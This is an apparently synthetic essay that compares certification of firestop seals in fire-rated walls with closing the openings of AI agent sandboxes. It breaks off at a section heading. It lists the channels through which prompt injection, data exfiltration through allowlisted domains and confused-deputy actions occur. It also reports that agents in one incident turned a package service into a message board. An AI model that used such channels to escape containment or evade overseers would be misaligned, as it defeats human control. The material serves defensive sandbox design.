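# Certifying every opening in an AI sandbox: what the fire-wall rule for pipes, cables and doors can teach

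## Fire walls, AI sandboxes and the openings in both

A fire-resistance-rated wall holds back a fire for a stated time, commonly one to four hours. An AI sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, programs and networks an AI system can reach. Both need openings. A room needs a door, a power cable and usually a pipe or two, and an AI system that can reach nothing can do very little work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran into this problem with existing sandboxes. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, some ran code securely but cut the system off from the internet or from files, so the institute built its own.

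Any hole in a barrier can make the barrier fail. Building codes therefore allow a pipe, cable or door through a fire-rated wall only if the builder closes the gap by a method that has passed a test for that purpose. AI sandboxes have the same problem with tools, network connections and shared services. In both settings, an opening is any place where someone deliberately lets something through a barrier. Building codes call an opening for a pipe or cable a penetration. A closure is whatever protects the opening, such as a fire door in a wall or a filter in a sandbox.

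### What a fire-rated wall does

Besides stopping flames, a fire-rated wall has to carry its load, stay in one piece, and stay cool enough on the far side that furniture, curtains or paper there do not catch fire, according to the International Code Council, which publishes the International Building Code used in most of the United States. The wall's rating is its performance in hours, measured in a furnace, and it applies to the assembly that was tested. Hoz (2022) warns in *Passive fire protection in the International Building Code* that adding something that was not in the tested assembly may lower the rating, and that the code then requires data for the building department.

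Closures don't have to do as much as walls. A steel fire door may glow red hot on the safe side and still meet its rating, because it only has to plug the hole while the wall holds back most of the fire. The Council compares the door to the Dutch boy with his finger in the dike.

For pipes and cables, the closure is part of a firestop system, a specific combination of wall or floor, penetrating item and sealing material that a laboratory tests together. Installers look up these combinations in listings, which are entries published by an independent body to show that a product or assembly passed a specified test under specified conditions. Even small gaps matter. Knott (2010), in *Common Firestop Code Violations*, describes a 20-foot room divided across the middle by a rated wall with one pencil-sized hole, and says smoke would overcome a person on the far side in three minutes and 40 seconds.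 The figure comes from an industry group, the International Firestop Council, and Knott gives no details of a test behind it, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

The code reserves the term "fire wall" for a wall that must stay standing even if the building on either side collapses, though in everyday speech the term covers any fire-resistance-rated wall. A fire wall runs from the foundation to or through the roof, and the code treats the two sides as separate buildings. A fire barrier divides spaces inside a single building. It may rely on the building's frame for support, so it can fall if the frame does. Karuppiah (2025), in *Fire Walls vs. Fire-Resistance-Rated Walls*, compares the fire wall to a goalkeeper and the other rated walls to a midfield that depends on the rest of the team.

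The collapse rule applies even to small parts. Where steel framing ties into a masonry fire wall, engineers can use zinc anchors that melt at around 790°F, so that a falling frame detaches from the wall instead of pulling it down. The International Code Council's *IBC Interpretation No. 31-07* (2007) confirms that plumbing, ducts and sprinkler lines through a fire wall must meet the same stability requirement.

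Fire walls and fire barriers may both have openings. SGH's *Navigating Fire and Smoke Separations in the Building Code* (2024), an engineering firm's brief, gives the same general limits for both: 156 square feet for a single opening and a quarter of the wall's length for all openings combined. There are some exceptions, mainly for buildings with sprinklers. AIA Minnesota's *Is it a Fire Wall* (2024) notes that a party wall, which stands on the property line between two buildings, normally can't have any openings. The building code can therefore forbid a new opening or limit its size, as well as require a tested closure.

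### Agents and sandboxes

An AI agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to the programmer Simon Willison's definition, which Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. A large language model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools it may use, then writes a call to one of them, such as a command to run or a page to fetch. An ordinary program around the model, called the runtime, carries out the call, adds the result to a transcript and passes the transcript back to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a limit on steps.

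Everything a tool returns ends up in the same transcript as the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone hides instructions in a web page, file or email and the model may follow them as if they came from the user.

The sandbox usually encloses the part of the loop that runs code, and the rest may run elsewhere. In AISI's tools, the controlling program stays outside and sends commands in. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent built on the company's Claude models, ran the whole loop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When that machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the locally installed programs that give the agent extra tools, which, like anything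 else that runs outside the sandbox, need closures of their own.

The difference between a fire wall and a fire barrier has a rough counterpart in AI sandboxes. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms around Cowork's virtual machine. Two work from outside the machine's operating system and would still work even if the agent took full control of that system, while the other four depend on the system staying secure. Pirch and colleagues describe a weaker arrangement in many open-source agents, where the model, tool execution and file access all operate at one level of trust. This arrangement resembles a fire barrier that depends on the building's frame for support.

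### One task and the openings it uses

Pirch and colleagues trace how an agent handles a small request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. Suppose the user also wants the dry afternoons marked in a calendar.

Suppose an agent's sandbox has no software for writing spreadsheets, so the agent runs a command to install a package, a bundle of ready-made code. The command sends traffic out of the sandbox, which is called egress. This traffic goes through a proxy, an intermediary that makes outside requests on the sandbox's behalf and can check them. The proxy compares the destination with an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or actions it permits. Often the destination is a package mirror, an internal server that passes on copies of public packages. The sandbox then receives and runs code that strangers wrote. The mirror may itself be connected to the public internet,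 because it has to get packages from somewhere. An agent that can misuse the mirror's connection has transitive access, which is access gained through a permitted service that can itself reach further.

Next the agent reads a weather service's web page, sending out the web address and receiving the page's text. In some products this traffic bypasses the sandbox's network controls. Cassidy's *Code sandbox*, the documentation for a workplace AI product, warns that the product's internet settings for code execution do not govern web search, web fetch or connectors to other services. An administrator who turns off internet access there closes one opening but leaves the others unchanged.

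To mark the calendar, the agent needs the calendar's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs) and a credential that proves it may act for the user. It may reach the API through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an AI system through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced this protocol in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Existing events, including invitations that other people wrote, come in through the connection, and new events go out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses a calendar bot as its example of excessive permission. The bot can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked.

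Finally, the agent writes a reply and saves the spreadsheet in a mounted folder, which is a folder on the user's own computer that appears inside the sandbox. The file remains after the session ends, so its contents can reach the user's other programs or the agent's next run. The reply is also an opening, because the user may act on it, for instance by following a link, and because it may reveal sensitive data. Pirch and colleagues note that the transcript behind the reply may contain such data that nobody meant to display, and that the agent's settings determine how much of the transcript appears.

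This one errand used seven openings: network egress, the package mirror, web fetch, the calendar connector, a credential, a mounted folder and the reply. The boundary between the sandbox and the host machine that ran the code is an eighth.

### What the closures have to stop

Closures on these openings have to stop three things: outside instructions coming in, data going out, and unauthorised actions outside the sandbox. A hidden line on the forecast page could redirect the agent. The agent could send out the user's calendar in a web request. Even without an attacker, it could cancel a meeting because the meeting fell on an afternoon forecast to be dry.

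A closure may work well against one of these and do nothing about another. Read-only access to the calendar would prevent the cancelled meeting, but the agent would still read a malicious invitation. In an example from Anthropic, a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can pass malware checks and still load a poisoned text file into the model's context. Allowlists also permit more than they appear to. After files left Cowork through an approved domain, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants every function available at that address, including any that can send data out.

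One harm can also lead to another, since data often gets out because an instruction got in. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a related pattern, the "confused deputy", in which a person with few permissions gets an agent with many to act for them. Checking permissions at the opening does little to prevent this, because the agent does hold the permission. The logs also look legitimate afterwards.

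### An inventory of channels

A channel is any route by which a sandboxed system sends or receives something across the boundary, whether or not anyone designed it for that use. The definition has to be this broad because agents can use services in unintended ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which agents turned an internal package service into a message board.

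| Channel | What crosses | Main concern | Example of a closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-execution host | Requests from sandboxed code to the machine underneath | Actions outside | Container or virtual machine |
| Network egress | Outbound connections and the replies to them | Data out | Proxy with an allowlist |
| Package mirror | Other people's code; requests the mirror passes on | Instructions in, transitive access | Installing packages before the agent starts |
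| Web fetch and search | Page text in; addresses and search terms out | Instructions in | Scanning text before the model reads it |
| MCP servers and API connectors | Data both ways; commands to outside services | All three | Read-only permission |
| Mounted files | The user's files in; new and changed files out | Instructions in, damage to files | Read-only or no-delete mode |
| Credentials | Authority to act as someone | Actions outside | Keeping them on the host; a limited token for each session |
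| Services shared with other agents | Files and messages from those agents | Instructions in, data out | A separate service for each agent |
| Output people read | Text, links and files | Data out | Hiding intermediate steps |

A single network setting can open many channels. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, offers three network presets for its sandboxes. The middle one, "balanced", blocks traffic by default but allows AI providers, package managers, operating-system packages, code hosts, container registries, cloud services and certificate checks. Vendors also differ on which openings users can close. In the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Network requirements*, users can switch off any group of allowed domains except package management.

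OpenAI's *Agent internet access* sets out finer controls for Codex, the company's coding agent. Internet access can be off entirely, or on with a list of permitted domains and permitted kinds of web request. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase uses the network to install packages. The system then removes any secrets, and the agent starts offline unless the user has chosen otherwise. This closes the package opening in the errand above before the agent starts, but an offline agent cannot fetch a package nobody thought of in advance.

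### The proposal

The proposal examined here makes three claims about AI sandboxes: every opening should be known, every opening should have a closure that has passed a test for that use, and that closure should appear in a listing by someone other than the builder. A person could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

One claim is that the builder can know every opening. For a wall, a plans examiner can go through a drawing and mark each pipe. This is harder for a sandbox's builders, because a channel may be a side effect of a service they installed for another reason. A complete list of openings matters for a sandbox for the same reason it does for a wall. Pirch and colleagues argue that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through a check, since an attacker who finds one channel restricted can choose another.

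The claim that each closure has passed a test *for that use* is strict, because a firestop system gets its rating as a combination. The nearest AI equivalent would be a particular proxy with a particular allowlist in front of a particular service. A general certificate for the proxy would not have covered the approved domain through which Cowork lost files, because the problem was what the service behind that domain could do. Unlike a copper pipe, a service can also change its behavior after approval. Anthropic points out that a remote MCP server can do so at any time after a user approves it.

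The remaining claim is that someone other than the builder should publish the listing. Vendors now do much of this checking themselves. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its own directory, and its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the directory held over 950 MCP servers in July 2026. The review is independent in the sense that companies such as Figma and Zoom build their own servers. But Anthropic sells the product the servers plug into, and a fuller directory makes that product more useful. An outside body would have no such stake, though it would have a great deal to test. Developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year.

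## Furnace tests of penetration seals and how installed seals perform

Outside bodies already test and list closures for fire-rated walls. In *Firestopping, Fireblocking, and Draftstopping*, a webinar for firestop contractors, McHugh and Walke (2024) count about 7,642 systems in the directory of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. Each seals a pipe, cable or other item that passes right through a rated wall or floor. The same directory has only about 2,051 fire-resistance designs for walls, floors and other parts of the building.

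A furnace test measures how a seal performs when it is new and the laboratory knows exactly what is in it. A seal above an office ceiling may perform worse, depending on who installed it and whether anyone has since pulled another cable through it.

### What the building code requires

The International Building Code is a model text that becomes law only where a state or city adopts it, often years later and with local changes. The International Code Council (ICC) revises it every three years. Building Safety Journal's *2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available* (2026) reported in July that the council had finished voting on the latest round of more than 2,300 proposed changes. ICC's *2027 International Building Code* was scheduled for release in mid-October 2026, and many places will therefore still be enforcing older editions.

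Section 714 of the code gives builders two main ways to take a pipe, cable or similar item through a rated wall. They can copy an opening that a laboratory tested as part of the whole wall, or they can add a separate firestop system. For a separate system, the 2018 wording in ICC's *Through-Penetration Firestop System Requirements for Heating, Ventilation, Air Conditioning* calls for "an approved penetration firestop system installed as tested". The test must follow the standard ASTM E814 or its close equivalent, UL 1479, and the system must resist flames for at least as long as the wall's rating.

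The code uses "listed" in a different sentence. The 2024 text of Section 714.2, reprinted in ICC's *IBC Fire Safety 2024* (2024), a volume of proposed amendments, requires installers to follow the manufacturer's instructions and the listing criteria for "a listed penetration firestop system". "Approved", which the code also uses, means acceptable to the building official, the local officer who enforces the code. A listing comes from an outside body that the official accepts.

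UL Solutions' *Firestop and Joint Application Guide* (2024) says that model codes require these assemblies to be listed, which fairly describes normal practice. But a laboratory only measures the system's performance, and a listing body only publishes the result. The building official decides whether to allow the system in a particular building. Codes often call the official or agency with this power the authority having jurisdiction.

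### Doors and ducts

Section 716 covers doors and windows. Laboratories test a fire door separately from the wall around it, and the result is a "fire protection rating". HCAI's *2026 IOR Recertification Fire Life Safety*, a set of training slides for California hospital inspectors, defines this rating as the time an opening protective, such as a fire door, can confine a fire. A two-hour wall usually needs only a 1½-hour door, and a 20-minute door is often enough in a one-hour corridor wall.

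The usual reason for the lower rating is that people have to keep a doorway clear, so there is normally less fuel, such as a bookcase, next to the door than next to the wall. The door also has to close and latch by itself, because even a rated door gives no protection when it is propped open.

Section 717 covers ducts. Many ducts through rated walls need a fire damper, a set of blades or a folding curtain that shuts when heat melts a metal link. Like a door, a damper works only if it closes when it should. Dampers normally need a 1½-hour rating in walls rated below three hours, and a three-hour rating in walls rated for three hours or more.

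An extra closure can also cause trouble. One proposal in the ICC volume would remove the closure required between a building's waste chute and the room where the waste lands. Its supporters argued that a damper there could close by mistake, so that waste would pile up on it and create a fire hazard. The room already has rated walls separating it from the rest of the building. The supporters estimated that the change would save about $1,000 per damper.

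### The furnace test, step by step

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Fire Tests of Penetration Firestop Systems* (2023) sets out the procedure for testing seals around pipes and cables. The laboratory runs the pipe or cables through a section of wall or floor and seals the gap. Testing the sealant alone wouldn't give the same data, because the pipe, the wall, the seal and the shape of the hole affect one another in a fire.

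The pipe or cable normally extends 12 inches into the furnace and 36 inches on the other side. The laboratory caps the furnace end. It lets the assembly dry before the test because water in damp concrete would absorb heat and make the seal look better than it is. Ideally, the assembly dries until its moisture is in balance with air at 50% humidity and 73°F.

The furnace then follows a fixed curve:

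| Time from start | Furnace temperature |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,000°F (538°C) |
| 10 minutes | 1,300°F (704°C) |
| 30 minutes | 1,550°F (843°C) |
| 1 hour | 1,700°F (927°C) |
| 2 hours | 1,850°F (1,010°C) |
| 4 hours | 2,000°F (1,093°C) |
| 8 hours | 2,300°F (1,260°C) |

Nearly half the temperature rise in a four-hour test comes in the first five minutes. After that, the furnace heats up more slowly until the test ends. A real fire grows and dies down with its supply of fuel and air, so an hour in the furnace doesn't correspond to an hour of any particular fire.

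After the first five minutes, the laboratory keeps the pressure on the furnace side at least 0.01 inch of water higher than on the cool side. This is about 2.5 pascals, or one forty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Even this small difference pushes hot gas outward through any gap. If the pressure were higher on the cool side, cool air would flow into the furnace through the gap, and a leaky seal could pass. The company paying for the test may specify a different pressure, but the report must then explain why.

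Meanwhile, temperature sensors on the cool side record how much heat gets through. Some sit on the seal, some on the wall at least 12 inches from any opening, and at least one on each type and size of pipe or cable, an inch from the seal. Insulating pads cover the sensors.

The last step is a blast of water from a fire hose, which tests whether the heated seal can withstand impact, erosion and sudden cooling. For ratings below four hours, the water pressure is 30 pounds per square inch at the base of the nozzle, and the spraying time depends on the rating and the area exposed. A one-hour system is sprayed for 0.6 seconds per square foot and a two-hour system for 1.5 seconds, so a two-hour system with 10 square feet exposed is sprayed for 15 seconds.

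The laboratory usually sprays a duplicate specimen with the hose, after it has been in the furnace for only half the rating period and never more than an hour. A two-hour seal can therefore pass without anyone spraying it after two hours of fire. If the testing body agrees, the sponsor may request a harder test, in which the laboratory sprays the original specimen straight after the full fire test.

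No furnace follows the curve perfectly. For ratings of an hour or more, the laboratory adjusts the result with a correction:

C = 2I(A − S) / [3(S + K)]

I is the time the seal lasted. A is the area under the furnace's actual temperature curve over the first three-quarters of that time, and S is the area under the standard curve for the same period. K is a fixed allowance of 54 Fahrenheit degree-hours for the delay in the furnace sensors. C is the correction, in the same units as I. It adds a little to the seal's time if the furnace ran too hot and subtracts a little if it ran too cool. In a two-hour test where the area under the curve was 3% too large, the correction would add a little over two minutes.

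### What the ratings measure

The F (flame) rating is how long the system keeps flames from passing through or breaking out on the cool side. The seal must also stay in place and survive the hose test without a gap that lets water shoot through. Knott notes that this rating is mandatory for penetration systems.

The T rating, for temperature, also requires that no sensor on the seal, pipe or cable rise more than 325°F above its starting temperature. A bare metal pipe carries heat through the wall so well that a system can have an F rating of two hours and a T rating of zero. This is acceptable in most walls, but the rules are stricter for floors because people put things on them. According to ICC's guide for plumbers, the 2018 rule for floors requires both ratings to be at least one hour and no less than the floor's own rating, with some exceptions.

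The L rating, which comes from UL 1479, measures air leakage and matters most in smoke barriers, which are walls and floors meant to hold back smoke. *What Code We Do For You* (McHugh, 2024) gives the code's limits as 5 cubic feet per minute for each square foot of opening, and 50 cubic feet per minute for all the systems in any 100 square feet of wall or floor. The laboratory measures leakage at room temperature and at high temperature, under a pressure of 0.30 inch of water, which is 30 times the minimum pressure in the furnace test. An optional W rating covers water resistance.

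The difference between F and L ratings matters for how long people can stay on the far side of a wall. A one-hour F rating means that the seal held back flame for an hour in the furnace. ICC's plumbing guide wrongly treats that hour as time to escape, and its example is someone standing safely for an hour in the other half of a divided room. An F rating puts no limit on smoke, so although laboratories note any smoke they see, a system can leak it and still pass. The guide itself reports that three-quarters of fire deaths come from smoke inhalation.

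ASTM itself says that its test doesn't predict how a seal would perform if a cable support collapsed or debris fell on it, or show whether the seal is reusable after a fire. ASTM has also never determined the method's precision or bias, so the standard gives no figure for how much the result would vary if two laboratories tested the same system.

### How to read a listing

One example from UL's directory is W-L-1054. The W means the system is for a wall, and the L means a framed wall, such as plasterboard on studs. Numbers from 1000 to 1999 are for metal pipes, conduits and tubes, and the remaining digits identify the specific system. The full entry gives the permitted wall construction, the pipe sizes, the width of the gap around the pipe and the depth of sealant.

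If a plumber replaces the metal pipe with a plastic one, W-L-1054 no longer applies, because plastic pipes have their own series, from 2000 to 2999. A metal pipe stays in place in a fire and the gap around it stays about the same, but a plastic pipe melts away and leaves a hole that the seal has to expand to fill. A seal designed for a steel pipe may not expand enough. Materials that expand this way are called intumescent, and ICC says some grow to 35 times their original size.

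The installation also falls outside this listing if the stud wall is replaced with a concrete one or the gap is wider than the entry allows. The seal may not be any weaker, but nobody has tested the combination, so the published rating doesn't cover it. Listings do allow some variation, often a range of pipe sizes or several types of wall. McHugh and Walke write that someone has to evaluate any difference beyond those ranges before the installation can count as rated.

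### Exceptions, and what lies beyond the seal

Section 714 lets builders seal some openings without a listed system. In a concrete or masonry wall, they can fill the gap around a steel, iron or copper pipe with concrete, grout or mortar, materials so familiar that the code describes the method itself. The pipe can be at most 6 inches in nominal diameter, and the opening at most 144 square inches. The filling has to go through the full thickness of the wall, or as much of it as the rating requires.

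Small steel electrical boxes get similar treatment. They usually sit in one face of a wall without passing through the other, which the code calls a membrane penetration. In walls rated for up to two hours, each box may cover up to 16 square inches, and the openings together may take up no more than 100 square inches in any 100 square feet of wall. The gap around a box can be no more than an eighth of an inch. Boxes on opposite sides of the wall must be separated, commonly by 24 inches horizontally, so that their holes don't in effect form a single opening through the wall.

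An older exception shows how a simplified test can stay in use after it has served its purpose. In 1979, two years before ASTM first approved E814, a predecessor of today's codes described a fire test for penetration seals in a single paragraph. To pass, the material around a metal pipe had to stop flames and hot gases from igniting cotton waste on the other side. When the codes adopted the full tests in the early 1990s, they kept the cotton test as an exception.

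ICC's Fire Code Action Committee proposed deleting the paragraph that describes this test method in 2024. The committee pointed out that the paragraph doesn't specify the size of the furnace, the design of the sample or how to prepare and place the cotton, and that it doesn't include a hose test. This created two levels of performance for the same kind of opening. The committee knew of only one series of tests that had used the method since 1987. McHugh reports that the proposal, with some modifications, passed its first committee hearing 12–0.

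Under an exception in the 2024 code, penetrations in the concrete floors of parking garages need no closure where there is parking both above and below. The Fire Code Action Committee objected, showing a photograph of a hole about a foot square in a hotel garage in St. Louis, roughly four feet from a parked car. It argued that modern cars burn differently from older ones because they contain more plastic, and that battery fires spread quickly. It estimated that a proper seal costs $35 to $50. The committee's proposal to narrow the exception passed the first hearing 7 to 4, while a contractors' group's proposal to delete the exception lost 10 to 1.

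The dissimilar-materials rule forbids connecting a noncombustible pipe to a combustible one beyond the firestop unless someone can show that the wall will still hold back fire. Without this rule, a plumber could run a short piece of steel pipe through a correctly sealed hole and join it to plastic on both sides. In a fire, the plastic would burn away, and the fire could travel through the steel pipe even with the seal around it intact.

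This is the closest the fire code comes to a rule about transitive access, such as an agent's reach through a package mirror. A building inspector can often follow a pipe to see where it goes, but the owner of a sandbox may have no way to inspect the services that a permitted service can reach.

### When no tested system fits

The Fire Code Action Committee counts over 10,000 listed systems, including seals for joints between walls and floors, but says installers often run into conditions that none of them match. For example, a beam may sit too close to a pipe, or two pipes may share a hole that the designer meant for one.

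In these cases the industry uses an engineering judgment, a written opinion that a particular untested arrangement will keep the required rating. The author works from tests of similar systems, ideally ones on either side of the untested case. If a seal passed with a half-inch gap and with a two-inch gap, it is reasonable to argue that it would pass with a one-inch gap if everything else is the same. The argument is much weaker for a three-inch gap.

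ICC says judgments may come from fire protection engineers, independent testing agencies or, most often, the technical staff of firestop manufacturers. Manufacturers usually provide them free of charge, while an engineer's professional seal can cost $1,000 to $2,000. A builder with a deadline therefore has good reason to ask the manufacturer whether its own sealant will work. The manufacturer knows its test data better than anyone, but it also has an interest in making the sale.

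The building official is supposed to be the safeguard. UL Solutions' *Technical Evaluation Developer Program Requirements For the Firestop Industry Manual*, which sets rules for manufacturers that write these opinions, always leaves the final decision to the authority having jurisdiction. The International Firestop Council, the manufacturers' trade group, tells designers to mark on their plans which details rely on a judgment, so that the official can review them and the inspector can find them.

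The code has surprisingly few rules on expert opinions about untested firestops. In 2024 the Fire Code Action Committee proposed adding a sentence that required enough documentation to show that any departure from a tested system would not reduce the rating. The proposal lost 11 to 1 at its first hearing. More than 10,000 combinations have been tested, but firestopping still depends every day on expert opinion about untested ones. AI channels vary more than pipes do, so a listing scheme for them would probably rely on such opinions even more.

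### Inspecting the finished seal

A tested system only helps if the installer builds it as tested. ICC advises following the listing exactly. A companion guide from ASTM (2023) adds that even a competent contractor can produce a deficient seal if the test report, the listing or the project documents leave something out.

Since its 2012 edition, the code has required special inspection in some buildings, where a trained inspector checks the firestops in addition to the usual visit from the local building department. According to the International Firestop Council, the requirement covers high-rises, buildings in the code's higher risk categories (III and IV), and residential fire areas with more than 250 occupants. In other buildings, a general building inspector normally looks at the firestops along with everything else.

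The inspector mainly checks whether the seal matches its listing. The Council's checklist covers the wall, the pipe or cable, the size of the gap, the packing and the depth of the sealant. The Council recommends bringing a flashlight, a measuring device and a cutting tool, because some faults are invisible from outside. For example, a bead of red sealant looks much the same whether it is a quarter of an inch deep or a full inch. Inspectors should also look at the empty containers to check that the installer used the right product and enough of it. They must do all this before a ceiling covers the seal.

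Inspectors check only a sample of seals this closely. ASTM E2174, the standard for these inspections, lets the inspector either watch the installation of at least 10% of each type of firestop or cut some open afterward. An inspector who cuts them open must do so for at least 2% of each type, and no fewer than one, on each floor or each 10,000 square feet of a larger floor.

If 10 of the 200 seals of one type on a floor are defective, an inspector who cuts open four at random has about an 81% chance of finding no defective ones. An inspector who instead watches 20 randomly chosen seals being installed has about a 34% chance of missing all 10 defective ones, and a higher chance if the installer works more carefully while watched. Sampling is good at catching a contractor who gets most seals wrong, but it will often miss a few bad seals among many good ones, and fire can spread through a single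 defective seal.

The firestop contractors' trade association has tried for years to tighten this part of the system. McHugh describes the votes on its proposals at the first hearings in April 2024. A proposal to require that installers in high-rises and other large or important buildings be qualified by testing laboratories lost 13 to none, after failing in four earlier rounds. Two proposals for a permanent label beside each seal lost 11 to none, though the proponents estimated the cost at about 10 cents per label. An exam for special inspectors and a rule that listings and instructions must be available on site won approval.

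These groups would profit from stricter rules, since their members do the work, but they have a point about the labels. Without a label, an inspector has to work out which of several thousand systems a seal was meant to be before judging whether it is correct. The owner has the same problem years later at the building's annual visual inspection.

### The Browns Ferry fire

The best-known failure of a penetration seal happened on March 22, 1975, at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Workers had disturbed a seal where cables passed from a room below the control room into the reactor building. They were looking for air leaks with a candle, whose flame would bend in a draft. One of them stuffed soft polyurethane foam into a leak, and the candle set it on fire.

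The reactor building was at lower air pressure than the room where the men stood, so a draft pulled the flame into the opening. The fire then spread along the cables on the far side, where it was hard to reach. It burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, many of them part of safety systems. One of the two reactors then running lost its emergency core cooling systems. Operators cooled both reactors by other means, and radiation releases stayed within normal limits.

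The plant's designers had specified foam with a fire-retardant coating for these seals. The foam that caught fire was a different type, had no coating, and was in an opening that people were still working on. The workers would have learned nothing about that seal from even a perfect test of the original design. The air pressure also mattered, which is one reason it is useful that the modern furnace test controls it.

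The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with new fire rules, which took effect in 1981. They required fire tests for cable penetration seals, including a hose test. In case a seal failed anyway, plants also had to protect at least one set of the equipment needed for safe shutdown, for example by putting a three-hour barrier between it and the backup set. At Browns Ferry, cables for systems meant to back each other up had run close enough together for one fire to damage both.

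Installed seals still had problems despite the tests. In 1988 the Commission warned plant operators about silicone foam seals with voids, gaps and splits. Some of these faults were inside the seal, where an inspector looking at the surface would not see them.

### How often installed closures fail

Browns Ferry was a single fire, so it can't provide a failure rate. Rates have been published for whole walls, but most are expert estimates. Bukowski, Budnick and Schemel collected several in *Estimates of the Operational Reliability of Fire Protection Systems* (1999). Australian engineering guidelines assumed that a masonry or plasterboard wall would work 95% of the time if it had no openings, and 90% if it had an opening with an automatic closer. On these figures, adding one such opening doubles the chance of failure from 5% to 10%.

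A panel of British experts was more pessimistic. It put the reliability of masonry walls at 81% and plasterboard partitions at 69%, and thought there was a 29% chance that someone would have fixed an opening open. Both groups were giving opinions, not measurements from a sample of buildings, and the gap between 95% and 69% for much the same kind of wall suggests how uncertain they were. Their estimates are also mainly about doors and don't isolate the effect of a missing firestop around a pipe.

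The UK's Fire Door Inspection Scheme reported that about three-quarters of the more than 100,000 doors its inspectors examined in 2019 did not meet the required standard. Many of the faults were maintenance problems, and some may have made little difference in a fire. Owners are also more likely to call an inspector when they suspect a problem, so the proportion among all fire doors could well be lower. Even so, it would have to be very much lower before anyone could assume from a good label that the door itself is sound.

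Comparable counts for pipe and cable seals are hard to find, but they would be useful because even a small defect rate adds up across a wall. If each seal had a 1% chance of a serious defect, and the defects were independent, a wall with 50 seals would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one. Real defects tend to cluster, because the same careless installer may do a whole floor, so the chance that a given wall has any defect could be lower, but the bad walls could have many more defects.

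Even the best of these systems can't be the only protection. ICC cites National Fire Protection Association figures showing that sprinklers work effectively in 88% of the fires large enough to set them off, to explain why a building with sprinklers still needs firestops. Conversely, a building can survive a bad seal if its sprinklers work, and Browns Ferry survived one because its operators found another way to cool the reactors.

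## What security theory says about guarding every channel

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. On commercial computers of the time, a user who could write programs could often take control of the operating system and read other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that looked for a way to prevent this.

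Older defences mostly kept outsiders away from the computer. The panel assumed a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run any program, so the defence had to control what each program could reach. A sandboxed agent is in a similar position because its job includes running programs.

### A check on every access

The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, device or other program against a list of permitted uses. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. An agent's row might have "read" under the calendar and nothing under the payroll file.

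Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. Programs must not be able to tamper with it, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If it is too big to test completely, nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements, so there is no basis for certifying the system.

A Honeywell computer of the time shows how a system could fail. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, which ran mostly with that check switched off. The operating system had therefore become part of the security mechanism. With its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

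A sandbox's proxy can do better, because it can run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter it, and a program that compares an address with an allowlist can be short. Making sure that all traffic goes through the proxy is harder. In the workplace product, for example, web fetch and connectors bypass the network setting. Even if all traffic goes through a filter that uses a language model to judge requests, nobody can completely test the filter, because the model accepts any text.

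Many open-source agents have a single level of trust. This breaks the tampering requirement, because an attacker who took over the code that processes input might also be able to change the file-access rules. Pirch and colleagues found this weakness in all four agents they tested.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned the "no way around" requirement into a general design principle called complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object. The paper describes a wall around each object, with a guarded door in it. The guard has to be there during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal use. That requirement would have helped at Browns Ferry, where the seal failed while people were working on it.

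They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision. If the permission changes, the system has to update the remembered decision. A user's one-time approval of an MCP server has this problem whenever the server changes.

Another of their principles explains why an allowlist is usually safer than a blocklist. If someone leaves a legitimate site off an allowlist, a user soon complains. But a dangerous site missing from a blocklist may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it, because everything seems to work.

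Complete mediation has influenced practice less than these arguments might suggest. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) lists it, along with simplicity, among the principles that "failed to thrive". Giving each program only the privileges it needs did become standard advice.

### What a failed attack proves

Anderson was sceptical of certifying a computer by hiring people to break into it. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, and fixing the flaws they find doesn't show that there are no others. If the team finds nothing, the system's security is still unknown. The panel knew of no such team that had ever failed to get in.

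*The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a US government report from 1992, describes the same frustration. Each round of testing and repair turned up more flaws, and it was never clear when to stop, since a test might find nothing either because the system was strong or because the tester was tired.

A furnace test is more informative than a sandbox test because fire, unlike an attacker, doesn't look for weaknesses. A seal that lasts two hours on the standard fire curve has resisted a known amount of heat, whereas a sandbox test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

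Anderson's alternative was to prove the design secure and then show that the finished system matched it. This is possible for a small mechanism with a precise job, but much harder for a whole operating system or an agent with dozens of tools.

### The confinement problem

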